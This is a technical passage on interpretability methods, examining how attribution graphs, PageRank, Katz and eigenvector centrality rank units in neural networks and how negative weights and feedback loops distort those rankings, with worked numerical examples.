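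The most influential features are also not always enough to produce an answer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes amplifying features linked to Facebook to make a model name Facebook's founder when the prompt was about another company. Amplifying all 67 features sometimes worked, but amplifying only the top one, three, five or ten by influence never did, at any of four strengths. With only the top feature amplified, for example, the model kept writing about the founder of Alibaba.

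### What the graph leaves out

Because attention is frozen, an attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not how the model found it. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

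Their ablations can't reveal this problem because attention stays frozen during them too. In the "DAG" prompt, for example, the word "National" has almost no influence. They suspect it matters mainly by affecting attention. If so, removing it with attention frozen would wrongly confirm its low rank.

Error nodes leave another gap because they have no inputs, so a walk that reaches one ends before it gets to the prompt. On a prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

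The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. The suppression therefore doesn't count toward the ranking of the known-person features, although removing the known-person features could make the model decline.

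Finally, a ranking for one prompt doesn't show which features the model depends on in general. Ameisen and colleagues also calculated a single set of weights between features for all prompts, leaving out attention. Many of the largest weights made no sense because they linked features that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights. A ranking from weights alone would count such weights in full, although they have no effect in practice.

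To reduce this problem, they multiplied the weight from feature i to feature j by E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ], where E is an average over many tokens. This makes the weight zero if the two features are never active together. Many more of the top connections made sense after this change, but some tiny weights became large, so the result depends heavily on which features tend to be active together.

### Images, edited facts and chains of reasoning

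Other researchers soon adopted the method. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs for public models with up to 27 billion parameters. It uses the same 80% and 98% thresholds by default, so these values, which were chosen by hand for readability, have become a common standard.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in several steps. Each graph in their paper, *DifFRACT*, explains one feature at one step instead of a whole image. The graphs start with about 10,000 nodes because an image has many positions. *DifFRACT* merges the nodes for the same feature at different positions, which leaves about 1,000, and then prunes by influence with the usual thresholds. Merging adds up the signed edges, so a feature that excites the target at one position and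 inhibits it at another can seem to have no effect.

To test the graphs, Mazur and colleagues tried to stop the model from giving objects their usual colour when the prompt asked for another. Altering features chosen from the graph worked more often than altering the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than altering the same number of features chosen because they were active together with the target. The second comparison is useful because co-activation graphs also rely on which features are active together.

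In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the matrix B to choose which features to change when they update a fact that a language model has learned. They build a graph for the old answer, prune it by total influence, and train new outputs for the remaining features at the last token of the subject's name. Models edited this way kept their general abilities after 3,000 edits in a row, while models edited with other methods gradually got worse.

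This shows that a small set of features is enough to change an answer, but not that the original answer depended on them, since training can adapt whichever features one selects. Liu and colleagues also define A as the raw attributions, without dividing by each node's total input. Unless they rescale it before calculating B, every path counts its intermediate activations twice, as in the example with unit m. They say A must have a norm below 1 for the series to converge, but this isn't necessary in a graph without loops.

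About half of the selected nodes were at the last token of the prompt, and over three quarters were at either that token or the last token of the subject. Some of this concentration is expected, because every backward walk starts at the last token of the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply the same formula to text instead of features. Their nodes are the sentences of a prompt and of the model's answer, and an edge estimates how much an earlier sentence affected a later one. They set negative edges to zero, scale the edges into each generated sentence to sum to 1, and calculate A(I − A)⁻¹, which equals B. A prompt sentence can then get credit for affecting the final answer through an intermediate reasoning step.

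They tested this by deleting sentences from the prompt, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how quickly the original answer became less probable. Including indirect effects gave better results than counting only the direct effect of each prompt sentence in all 120 comparisons, which covered four models, three datasets, five ways of estimating the edges and two versions of the test. The average gain was between 11% and 16%, depending on the dataset and model.

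Walker and Ewetz also tested whether normalising matters. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter model on one dataset, where a lower score is better:

| | Edges from deleting sentences | Edges from attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects only | 0.241 | 0.364 |
| All paths, raw edges | 0.214 | 0.354 |
| All paths, negative edges set to zero | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| All paths, normalised as well | 0.186 | 0.351 |

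They conclude that normalising helps consistently, but it clearly helped only when the edges were measured by deleting sentences. Those edges are falls in log-probability, which can be well above 1. A chain of four edges of 3 each has a product of 81, so without normalising, long chains can outweigh everything else. In one of their examples, a single sentence that they weren't trying to explain received nearly all the credit.

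### PageRank on merged graphs

Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) apply PageRank itself to attribution graphs in *GraphGhost*. They build the graphs for the tokens in a model's answers and merge them across a whole dataset, adding up repeated edges. Each node is a token at a particular layer, such as the full stop at layer 25. Before running PageRank, they reverse the edges that lead to the output tokens and leave the other edges pointing forward.

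To test the ranking, they muted nodes by setting the model's activity to zero wherever that token occurred at that layer. Another language model judged whether the answer had changed. These are the average shares of answers that changed:

| | Nodes ranked 1–10 | Nodes ranked 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% |

The order is right in all three models, but the difference is small in the largest one. Token frequency could explain much of the result. The most damaging node in every model was the space token at a late layer, and muting it changed up to 97% of answers. Spaces and full stops occur throughout a text, so muting them disrupts many positions at once, and they also collect many edges when the graphs are merged. Ranking the nodes by frequency would be a simple check, but Dai and colleagues compared only the two groups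 in the table.

The direction of the edges may also favour late layers. Walkers that follow edges forward tend to collect at later features, and the reversed output edges send more walkers to features that feed the output directly. This design may partly explain why Dai and colleagues found that the top nodes were mostly in the upper layers.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It includes each node's PageRank as only one of several measurements that describe an attribution graph.

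### How thresholds and dictionaries change the graph

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned the same attribution graph with several pairs of thresholds to find out which edges are stable. For the prompt "The capital of France is", these were the results of three pairs:

| Node and edge thresholds | Edges kept | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 95% | 625 | 78% |
| 80% and 98% | 6,917 | 88% |
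| 90% and 99% | 25,478 | 93% |

Only 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any of the three graphs appeared in all three. To measure the overlap between each pair of graphs, Parekh divided the number of shared edges by the number that appeared in at least one of the two. The average overlap was 0.13.

The low overlap is almost entirely due to the graphs' different sizes. The smallest graph's 625 edges are all in the middle one, and the largest graph contains every edge in both. When one graph contains another, their overlap is the smaller graph's size divided by the larger's. The three ratios are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.27, which average 0.13. The graphs cut the ranking off at different points, but they are consistent about which edges come first.

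A finer grid of 25 threshold pairs revealed some instability. Only 180 edges appeared in every graph, even though the grid included the pair that had kept 625. So some edges in the smallest graph disappeared when one or both thresholds were looser. This is probably because the algorithm recalculates the shares and influence after it removes nodes. Keeping more nodes changes the edges' scores, and some fall below the cut-off.

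Parekh also tested whether the stable part of the graph matters to the model. Zeroing the model's activity at the layers and positions of the stable nodes lowered the correct answer's score by 22.2 on average, compared with 20.1 for random places and 16.1 for places matched by layer and type of position. The drop for the stable nodes was only slightly larger than for random places, which suggests that zeroing that many places breaks the model wherever they are.

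A reverse test better separated the stable places from the random and matched ones. Parekh zeroed a random half of all places and then restored some of them. Restoring the stable places raised the score by 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random places and 1.6 for matched ones. When Parekh substituted activity from another prompt instead of zeroing, the gains were 7.3, 3.5 and 0.4, and the stable places gave a larger gain than the random ones on only 12 of 20 prompts.

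The pruning rule matters as well as the threshold. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines edges in the same way but removes those with a small absolute value, whatever their influence on the output. Suppose an edge with a value of 10 leads to a feature that 1% of walks reach, and an edge with a value of 0.5 is the only input to a feature that half of all walks reach. A cut-off of 1 keeps the first edge and removes the second, although at least 50 times as many walks use the second.

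Parekh varied only the thresholds and left varying the dictionary, the set of features that the transcoder has learned, for future work. Ameisen and colleagues found large differences between the dictionaries of a cross-layer transcoder and a per-layer transcoder, in which each feature writes to only one layer. On one prompt, 61% of the influence came from tokens with the cross-layer transcoder and 37% with the per-layer transcoder. The rest came from errors, so with the per-layer transcoder most walks ended at an error before they reached the prompt.

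The per-layer graphs also contain long chains of similar features. On a prompt about Copenhagen, one path passed through Copenhagen features for seven steps, which the cross-layer transcoder combined into features at the first layer. If a walker enters such a chain and can't leave it, all the features in the chain get the same influence. They can then fill several of the top places and use up the node budget, even though together they do a single job.

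A larger dictionary can instead lower a feature's rank, because it tends to split general features into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. If a feature with an influence of 0.6 splits into three equal parts, each part scores 0.2 and ranks below a feature with 0.3, although the model depends on the three parts together as much as it did on the original. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand to address this, because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

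## What goes wrong when weights can be negative

A PageRank walker moves to its next node at random, with probabilities that can't be negative. Most rankings of neural network units therefore ignore minus signs. LLM-Rank uses the absolute values of weights, and circuit tracing uses the absolute values of attributions. This keeps the calculation stable, but it can give most of the credit to a unit that has no effect on the output.

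### Two paths that cancel

Suppose an input u feeds two hidden ReLU units, h1 and h2, and an input v feeds a third, h3. The three input weights are 1, and all biases are zero. The output is 3·h1 − 3·h2 + h3. If u and v are both 1, all three hidden units are 1 and the output is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The absolute values of the weights into the output add up to 7. A walker going back from the output moves to h1 or h2 with probability 3/7 each, and from there to u. It moves to h3 with probability 1/7, and from there to v. So u gets 6/7 of the influence and v gets 1/7. But removing u leaves the output at 1, because its two paths cancel, while removing v reduces the output to zero. Circuit tracing would give the same wrong scores, because every activation is 1, so each attribution equals its weight.

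The scores of the hidden units are correct. Removing h1 lowers the output by 3, removing h2 raises it by 3, and removing h3 lowers it by 1. The sizes of these changes are proportional to the units' scores of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. Each unit has only one path to the output, so nothing can cancel. Absolute values hide cancellation only when a unit has paths with different signs, so the scores of units far from the output are the least reliable.

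Wide layers make this worse. Suppose a unit reaches the output through 100 hidden units, and each path has a weight of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The absolute values add up to 100, but the signed total typically has a magnitude of around 10. Ranking by absolute values would give all such units the same score, even though some have almost no net effect and others have a net effect of 20. Training doesn't set signs at random, so real networks may have more or less cancellation than this.

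### What breaks if the signs stay

We could instead keep the signs and normalise as usual, but the results may not be valid probabilities. In the example, the weights into the output are 3, −3 and 1, which add up to 1, so dividing by their sum gives the walker "probabilities" of 300%, −300% and 100%. If the weight from h3 were 0.01 instead of 1, the first two would be 30,000% and −30,000%. If it were zero, the sum would be zero and we couldn't divide by it.

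Normalising in the forward direction causes a different error. The only weight out of h2 is −3, so its column also sums to −3. Dividing the weight by the column sum gives 1, which turns an inhibitory connection into an excitatory one.

Eigenvector centrality doesn't use probabilities, so it can accept negative weights. But the Perron–Frobenius theorem no longer guarantees a usable ranking. Take the earlier network in which P sends to itself and to Q with weight 1, and Q sends to P with weight 2. Changing only the signs has these effects:

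| Negative weights | Leading eigenvalue | Scores of P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 and 1 |
| P to Q and Q to P | 2 | 2 and −1 |
| All three | −2 | 2 and 1, but both change sign every round |
| Q to P only | Complex | Never settle |

In the last case, repeated multiplication from (1, 1) gives (−1, 1), (−3, −1), (−1, −3), (5, −1) and (7, 5). The two eigenvalues are complex numbers of equal size, so neither dominates.

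In *Generalizing Perron–Frobenius theory and eigenvector-based centralities to networks with complex edge weights*, Tian, Porter and Böttcher (2026) work out when the guarantee still holds. The second row of the table shows one such case, which they call structural balance. Every loop in that network has an even number of negative weights, and reversing the signs of all weights into and out of Q makes every weight positive. They prove that a balanced network has the same eigenvalues as the network with each weight replaced by its absolute value, and that the leading eigenvectors differ only in the signs of their entries. Ranking units by the absolute size of their scores therefore gives the same order whether or not the weights keep their signs.

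In a balanced network, all paths between the same two units have the same sign, so they can't cancel. The network of u and v isn't balanced, and large trained networks are unlikely to be. If ten paths run from an input to an output, and each is independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten have the same sign is 1 in 512.

Without balance, there may be no single leading eigenvalue. signnet's *Centrality*, the guide to a software package for signed networks, gives an example with nine nodes in three groups. Each node has positive ties to the two others in its group and a negative tie to one node in each of the other groups. The largest eigenvalues in absolute value are 3 and −3, and each has several independent eigenvectors, so the software returns an error instead of a ranking.

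### Ignoring the signs

Researchers have dealt with negative weights in several ways. Working backwards from the output without damping, these methods give u and v the following scores:

| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Every link set to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Negative links dropped | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Signed random walk | 0 | 1/7 |
| Signed path total | 0 | 1 |
| Excitation and inhibition kept separate | 3 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
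| Fall in output after removal | 0 | 1 |

Absolute values have one advantage if we leave the weights unnormalised. A ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, so setting a unit to zero in a feedforward ReLU network can't change the output by more than the unit's activation times the absolute total of its paths. This limit is 6 for u and 1 for v. A low absolute total is good evidence that the network doesn't depend on a unit, but a high one may only mean that large effects cancel.

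Dropping negative links, as Walker and Ewetz did in their graphs of sentences, has no such advantage. In the example, it gives h2 a score of zero, although removing h2 raises the output from 1 to 4.

Setting every link to 1 discards the strengths of the connections as well as their signs. *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes* (Manjunatha, Baron and colleagues, 2024) did this when calculating PageRank, to avoid problems with negative weights. The study looked for brain regions from which an experimenter could steer others with little energy. It used brain scans of 76 people to estimate how strongly 74 regions affect one another, and on average 40.1% of the links were negative.

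Their own results suggest that the strength of a single link affects how easily one region can be controlled from another, but its sign matters little. Stronger links lowered the energy needed for control, and the correlation was about as strong for positive links (0.40 in magnitude) as for negative links (0.41). This makes sense because an experimenter can push the first region up or down, so an inhibitory link is as useful as an excitatory one.

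Signs matter when several paths connect the same two regions. Manjunatha and colleagues calculate the energy by adding up the signed paths and then squaring the total, so opposing paths can cancel. The energy correlated more strongly with the signed total of direct and indirect effects, with an absolute correlation of 0.67 to 0.69. This is partly by construction, since they calculate the energy from such totals. But a ranking should also add up the signed paths before taking the absolute value.

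### Signed sums over paths

*Measuring net effects in signed ecological and social networks* (Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas, 2025) extends Katz centrality to negative weights by multiplying the signed weights along each path and adding up the paths, so two inhibitory links in a row count as a positive effect. The formula for Katz's matrix T and the limit on α stay the same. In simulated ecosystems, negative net effects correlated strongly with species extinction.

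With α = 1, the entry of T from u to the output is 1×3 + 1×(−3) = 0, and the entry from v is 1. In a linear network without loops, multiplying a unit's entry by its activation gives exactly the drop in output when that unit is set to zero.

The usual Katz score, which adds up a unit's effects on all other units, would still be wrong. Unit u has an effect of 1 on h1, 1 on h2 and 0 on the output, while v has an effect of 1 on h3 and 1 on the output. Both total 2, so u and v tie, although only v affects the output. Adding up effects on several outputs is risky for the same reason. A unit that raises the score of one answer by 3 and lowers that of another by 3 has a total of zero, yet it could decide which answer the network gives.

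ReLU units can make signed sums inaccurate even when every unit is on. Suppose an output is 2m + 2k, where m and k are ReLU units, and three inputs, s, r and w, are all 1. m receives s with weight 5 and r with weight −4, and k receives w with weight 1. m and k are both 1, so the output is 4.

| | s | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed path total | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Fall in output after removal | 2 | −8 | 2 |

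The signed totals are right for r and w but wrong for s, because removing s would lower m's total input to −4, and the ReLU keeps m's activation from going below zero.

### A walker that carries a sign

*Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* (2024) describes signed random walk with restart, a method that keeps track of signs by having the walker carry one. The walker starts with a plus sign and flips its sign whenever it follows a negative link. A node's score is the probability that the walker is there with a plus sign minus the probability that it is there with a minus sign. *Effective and Lightweight Representation Learning for Link Sign Prediction* (2024) classifies the method as a variant of personalised PageRank.

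In the first example, a walker moving backward from the output reaches u with a plus sign 3/7 of the time and a minus sign 3/7 of the time. The difference is zero, so v correctly ranks first. This gives the same result as running PageRank on signed weights divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is how Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas define signed PageRank. The absolute values in the denominator prevent division by a number near zero.

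But this normalisation gives misleading scores to units whose effects pass through a node with strongly opposing inputs. In the second example, half of the walkers go from the output to m and half to k. The absolute values of the weights into m add up to 9, so s scores 0.5 × 5/9 = 0.28 and r scores −0.22, while w gets the full 0.5 from k. The score of w is therefore more than twice the size of r's, although removing r changes the output four times as much as removing w.

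*Self-Explainable Graph Transformer for Link Sign Prediction* also describes two extra settings that weaken the rule that an enemy's enemy is a friend, because people don't always follow it. An artificial network doesn't need such settings as long as its units stay on, because the product of two negative weights in a row is positive, and so is their effect on the output.

### Tracking excitation and inhibition separately

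Subtracting negative effects from positive ones makes u look the same as a unit with no connections. Keeping separate totals for positive and negative effects avoids this. Connectome Interpreter's *Excitatory/Inhibitory "effective connectivity"*, the guide to a software package for wiring diagrams, explains how to compute both totals efficiently.

The method splits the table of weights into an excitatory part E and an inhibitory part I, both with positive entries. Over two steps, the total excitation is EE + II, since two inhibitory steps count as excitation, and the total inhibition is EI + IE. Multiplying these totals by E and I gives the totals for three steps, and so on. This takes far less work than listing every combination of excitatory and inhibitory steps, since a twelve-step path has 4,096 combinations.

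Connectome Interpreter assigns each of a biological neuron's outgoing connections to the positive or negative part based on the neuron's predicted neurotransmitter, so they all have the same sign. An artificial neuron can have outgoing weights of both signs, so one would have to split them one by one.

In the first example, u has an excitation of 3 and an inhibition of 3, while v has an excitation of 1 and no inhibition. Subtracting inhibition from excitation gives the signed sum, and adding them gives the absolute total. Excitation and inhibition don't by themselves rank u against v, but they show that u has large effects that happen to cancel, which makes u a good candidate for testing on other inputs.

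However, the guide notes that inhibiting an inhibitory neuron excites the target only if the inhibitory neuron was already active. The same is true of ReLU units.

### Scores for friends and enemies

Sociologists developed other signed scores for networks of people. Bonacich and Lloyd (2004), in *Calculating Status with Negative Relations*, use an eigenvector and accept its negative entries. In a monastery with two hostile factions, the monks' scores are positive in one faction and negative in the other. The size of a score measures a monk's status, which grows with friendly ties inside his faction and hostile ties to the other one.

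Everett and Borgatti (2014), in *Networks containing negative ties*, ask whether standard methods of network analysis apply to negative ties. Their score, PN centrality, resembles Katz centrality, but a negative tie to an important person lowers a person's score. *The Slashdot Zoo* (2017) uses signed scores to find both the best-liked users of a website and its trolls.

These scores can rank the same nodes very differently. The signnet guide compares the eigenvector score with PN centrality on a network of ten nodes, in which half of each node's ties are negative. Their rank correlation is −0.2, and the two nodes that share first place on the eigenvector score share only sixth place on PN centrality.

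These scores are still not good measures of dependence in a neural network. The eigenvector score still fails on a feedforward network. A negative weight also means something different from a hostile tie. The unit h2 inhibits the output, but the network depends on it as much as on h1. Sorting units from the most positive score to the most negative would put some of the most important ones last, as it would the leaders of one monastic faction.

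### Effects that balance on one input but not on another

The signed total of u depends only on the weights, so it is zero for every input. But a small change to the network makes u matter on some inputs. Suppose we add an input g that feeds h2 with weight −1. If g is 0, nothing changes. If g is 1, h2 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and switches off, so the output rises to 3 + 1 = 4. Removing u then lowers the output by 3.

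If g is 1 on half of the inputs, removing u changes the output by 1.5 on average, compared with 1 for v. The network therefore depends more on u, which agrees with the ranking by absolute values. But the signed total calculated from the weights is still zero for u, so a pruning method that relied on signed totals would remove u first.

A better method is to calculate the signed totals separately for each input, leaving out units that are off. This gives totals of 0 and 3 for u, and 1 and 1 for v, which match the effects of removing them. The next step is to take the absolute value for each input before averaging, because the signed effects of a unit that raises the output by 3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 3 on the other half would average to zero.

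Even this method can miss important units. When g is 1, its only path to the output runs through h2, which is off, so its signed total is zero. But removing g switches h2 back on and lowers the output from 4 to 1. Absolute totals based on all the weights would not miss g, because its path to the output has an absolute weight of 3.

### Choosing edges by magnitude

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested whether ignoring signs does harm in real language models. They looked for circuits, small parts of a model's graph that can perform a task without the rest. They scored each edge with a gradient-based estimate of how much it contributes to the model's performance, which is positive if the edge helps and negative if it hurts.

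They then chose edges for circuits of various sizes and measured each circuit's faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit performs exactly as well as the whole model. The benchmark they used has two measures. The first is higher when circuits perform better, so the standard method for it picks the edges with the highest signed scores. The second is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, and the standard method for it picks the edges with the largest absolute scores.

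Nikankin and colleagues report that choosing by absolute score alone often gives circuits that misrepresent the model's behaviour, because it can include too many negative edges. Their remedy is to reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and then fill the remaining places by absolute score. These are the distances from the whole model on the validation data, where lower is better:

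| Task and model | Absolute score only | Share reserved for positive edges |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 | 0.0411 | 0.0221 |
| Choosing the right name, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0217 |
| Choosing the right name, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0606 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1484 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1058 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0548 |

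The remedy nearly halved the distance in GPT-2, but it helped in only three of the six cases. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the reserved share separately for each case, using the same validation data, which favours their method.

On the test data, they combined the reserved share with an optimiser that chooses all the edges at once instead of layer by layer. The combination beat the standard method in four of the six cases, by 1% to 5%, and did worse in the other two, by 3% and 16%. In the four cases where it did better, adding the reserved share to the optimiser had made no difference on the validation data, so the gains probably came from the optimiser. The sign of an edge clearly carries useful information, but this remedy doesn't use it reliably.

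The example of u and v suggests why. If a circuit may include only two of the three edges into the output, choosing them by absolute score gives 3 − 3 = 0, and choosing them by signed score gives 3 + 1 = 4. The whole network outputs 1, which the weakest edge produces by itself. Sorting edges individually by either score misses this, because the best choice depends on which edges cancel.

The sign of a score can also vary from one sample of data to another. Nikankin and colleagues calculated the scores on ten samples and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores on the name task, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice. They then kept only edges whose average score was reliably positive or negative. This improved the measure that rewards performance in all six cases on the validation data. But it increased the distance from the whole model in four of the six,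 and in Qwen-2.5 on the name task the distance rose from 0.0254 to 0.2849. Apparently, some edges with unstable signs still matter to the model's behaviour.

### Signs in attribution graphs

Researchers still commonly ignore the signs of the weights when they rank the nodes of attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), for example, prunes a graph with *circuit-tracer*'s default method, changing only the influence threshold, and then uses a language model to describe the graph's features.

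A signed version is easy to define. Instead of dividing each edge by the sum of absolute inputs, one can divide it by the target's actual total input. In the small graph from the previous section, the token Y receives 6 from feature F and −2 from feature G, a total of 4. Half of G's own input comes from F. These are the influences on Y alone:

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shares | 0.875 | 0.25 |
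| Signed shares | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| Fall in Y after removal, as a fraction of Y | 1.25 | −0.5 |

F's signed influence on Y is 6/4 from its direct edge minus half of 2/4 from the path through G, for a total of 5/4. If biases are zero and both features respond linearly, removing F changes Y from 4 to −1, and removing G raises it from 4 to 6. The signed shares predict both changes exactly, but the absolute shares don't show that G lowers Y.

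The signed shares still become huge if a node's inputs nearly cancel. One can avoid dividing by multiplying the effective weights along each path, adding up the signed products, and multiplying that sum by the source's activation. With respect to Y, this gives 5 for F and −2 for G. With attention frozen and the same units on, the sum of the signed products, before it is multiplied by the activation, is the slope of the output with respect to the source's activation. A single backward pass computes this slope for every unit. A path-based ranking that handles signs and scale correctly is therefore the gradient multiplied by the activation, rather than PageRank.

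## What goes wrong when feedback is dense

In a network with loops, a unit's activity can return to it with a different size or sign and then go around again. A ranking has to account for every pass through the loops.

### Two units in a loop

Suppose units X and Y feed into each other, both with weight 0.9, and X also receives a constant input of 1. Each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. Once the activity settles, X = 1 + 0.9Y and Y = 0.9X, so X = 1 + 0.81X and X = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. The loop amplifies the input more than fivefold.

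If the weight from Y to X is −0.9 instead, X = 1 − 0.81X, so the loop damps the input and X settles at 1/1.81 ≈ 0.55.

The loop gain is the product of the weights around a loop, here 0.81 or −0.81. A unit on a single loop with gain L responds to an input of 1 with 1/(1 − L).

| Weights | Loop gain | X | X without Y | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 | 1 | 0.9 and −0.9 |
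| 0.9 and −0.9 | −0.81 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.9i and −0.9i |
| Absolute values of either | 0.81 | 5.26 | 1 | 0.9 and −0.9 |

Removing Y lowers X by 4.26 in the first network and raises it by 0.45 in the second. Using absolute values gives a predicted fall of 4.26 in both. One negative weight is enough to cause cancellation here, because the activity changes sign each time it goes round the loop, whereas cancellation in a network without loops needs two paths with opposite signs.

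The second network's eigenvalues are imaginary (multiples of the square root of −1). Suppose X receives a single pulse of 1 instead of a constant input. Y is 0.9 at the next step, and over the following three steps X is −0.81, Y is −0.73 and X is 0.66. On a plot of X against Y, the point makes a quarter-turn around the origin at each step, and its distance from the origin shrinks by 10%. The turn changes the proportions of any list of real scores, so no real eigenvector can rank the units. The complex eigenvectors only give a tie, because their entries for X and Y have the same absolute size.

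Signed Katz centrality can distinguish the two networks. For the second one, it sums the trips round the loop as 1 − 0.81 + 0.66 − 0.53 + …, which approaches 0.55. Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas use signed Katz centrality to measure both the whole network's effect on a node and a node's effect on the whole network.

The sum diverges if the loop gain is 1 or more in absolute value. With both weights at 1.2, the gain is 1.44 and X grows without limit. But the usual shortcut, solving the linear equations, still returns 1/(1 − 1.44) = −2.27, which would mean that a positive input makes X negative. One should therefore check the spectral radius before trusting scores from a matrix inverse.

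### Removing a unit from a loop

Sharkey (2017), in *A control analysis perspective on Katz centrality*, treats Katz scores as the activity of a linear network in which every node receives a constant input of 1. A node's importance is then the fall in total activity when it is removed. Sharkey gets a quick estimate of this fall by multiplying the node's receiving score by its sending score.

One of Sharkey's examples has eight nodes. Three sources feed a node that forms a loop with a second node, and the second node feeds three sinks. After discounting, each link has a weight of 0.85.

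| | Receiving score | Sending score | Product | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source | 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| First node in the loop | 15.9 | 14.5 | 230 | 63.7 |
| Second node in the loop | 14.5 | 15.9 | 230 | 63.7 |
| Each sink | 13.3 | 1 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The estimate is exact for sources and sinks but 3.6 times too large for the nodes in the loop. This factor equals 1/(1 − 0.85²), where 0.85² is the loop gain. Dividing the estimate by this factor corrects it, as dividing by G(u, u) did in the fly's influence model.

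*Updating Katz centrality by counting walks* (2024) approximates the effect of removing a node with first-passage walks, which visit their final node only at the last step. Every walk through a node consists of one first-passage walk to it, followed by any walk that starts there, so this method counts each lost walk exactly once.

In a network of 21 people who gave each other advice at work, Sharkey's estimate was too large for the most important people but put everyone in almost the right order. The Katz receiving score by itself ranked a different person first, someone with many incoming links but only three outgoing ones.

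The order can still be wrong if units differ in loop gain. Suppose a source sends to u and v, which both send to a target. The weights into and out of u are 1, and u also sends to itself with weight 0.8. The weights into and out of v are 3, and v has no loop. For u, the receiving and sending totals are both 5, so the product is 25, compared with 9 for v. But removing u lowers the target by 5, while removing v lowers it by 9.

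Sharkey assumes that no weight is negative, in which case removing a node can never raise the spectral radius. With negative weights, a removal can make a stable network unstable. For example, if the loop has weights of 0.9 and −0.9 and X also sends to itself with weight 1.1, X settles at 1.41 because the feedback through Y is negative. Without Y, X grows without limit. If we used absolute weights, removing Y would seem to make the network more stable, because the spectral radius would fall from 1.6 to 1.1.

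Removing nodes can also raise activity in larger models. *The Human Functional Brain Network Demonstrates Structural and Dynamical Resilience* describes a simulation of activity spreading through one person's brain network. Activity grew exponentially in 9 nodes before any were removed. After the 20% of nodes with the most connections were removed, it grew exponentially in 14, and total activity was higher.

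### A thousand units

Suppose each of N units sends its output to every unit, including itself, and the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√N. Tao (2010), in *Outliers in the spectrum of iid matrices with bounded rank perturbations*, states that the spectral radius of this weight matrix approaches 1 as N grows. He also states that if the weights have a nonzero mean instead, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and lies near N times that mean.

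Taking absolute values gives the weights a nonzero mean. For a normal distribution, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations. The separate eigenvalue is therefore about

N × √(2/π) / √N = √(2N/π),

which is 25 for N = 1,000. All other eigenvalues of the absolute matrix have a size of about 0.6 or less.

A unit's in-strength is a sum of N absolute weights, so its average is also about 25. Its standard deviation is only 0.6, because large and small weights average out. As a fraction of the average, the spread is

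√(π/2 − 1) / √N ≈ 0.76 / √N,

or 2.4% for N = 1,000. The absolute matrix is nearly constant in the sense that every unit receives almost the same total from much the same senders.

Eigenvector centrality adds almost nothing here, because the leading eigenvector is very close to a list of in-strengths. The first round of iteration gives the in-strengths, and the second changes their proportions by only about 0.06%, since each unit takes a weighted sum over 1,000 senders whose scores are already nearly equal.

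| Units | Spread of in-strength | Spectral radius, signed | Spectral radius, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 1 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1 | 80 |

Katz centrality on the absolute weights diverges unless α is below 1/25. At that limit, a three-step path counts for 1/16,000 of its actual weight. PageRank avoids the divergence by normalising, but its scores are even closer together, differing by about 2% with d = 0.85 and uniform restarts.

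To see how the true effects differ, suppose we multiply all the signed weights by 0.9 so that the network settles. Paths of k steps then contribute about 0.81ᵏ to the sum of a unit's squared effects on the others. Direct connections account for 19% of this sum and indirect paths for 81%, so a ranking that reduces to in-strength or out-strength ignores most of it.

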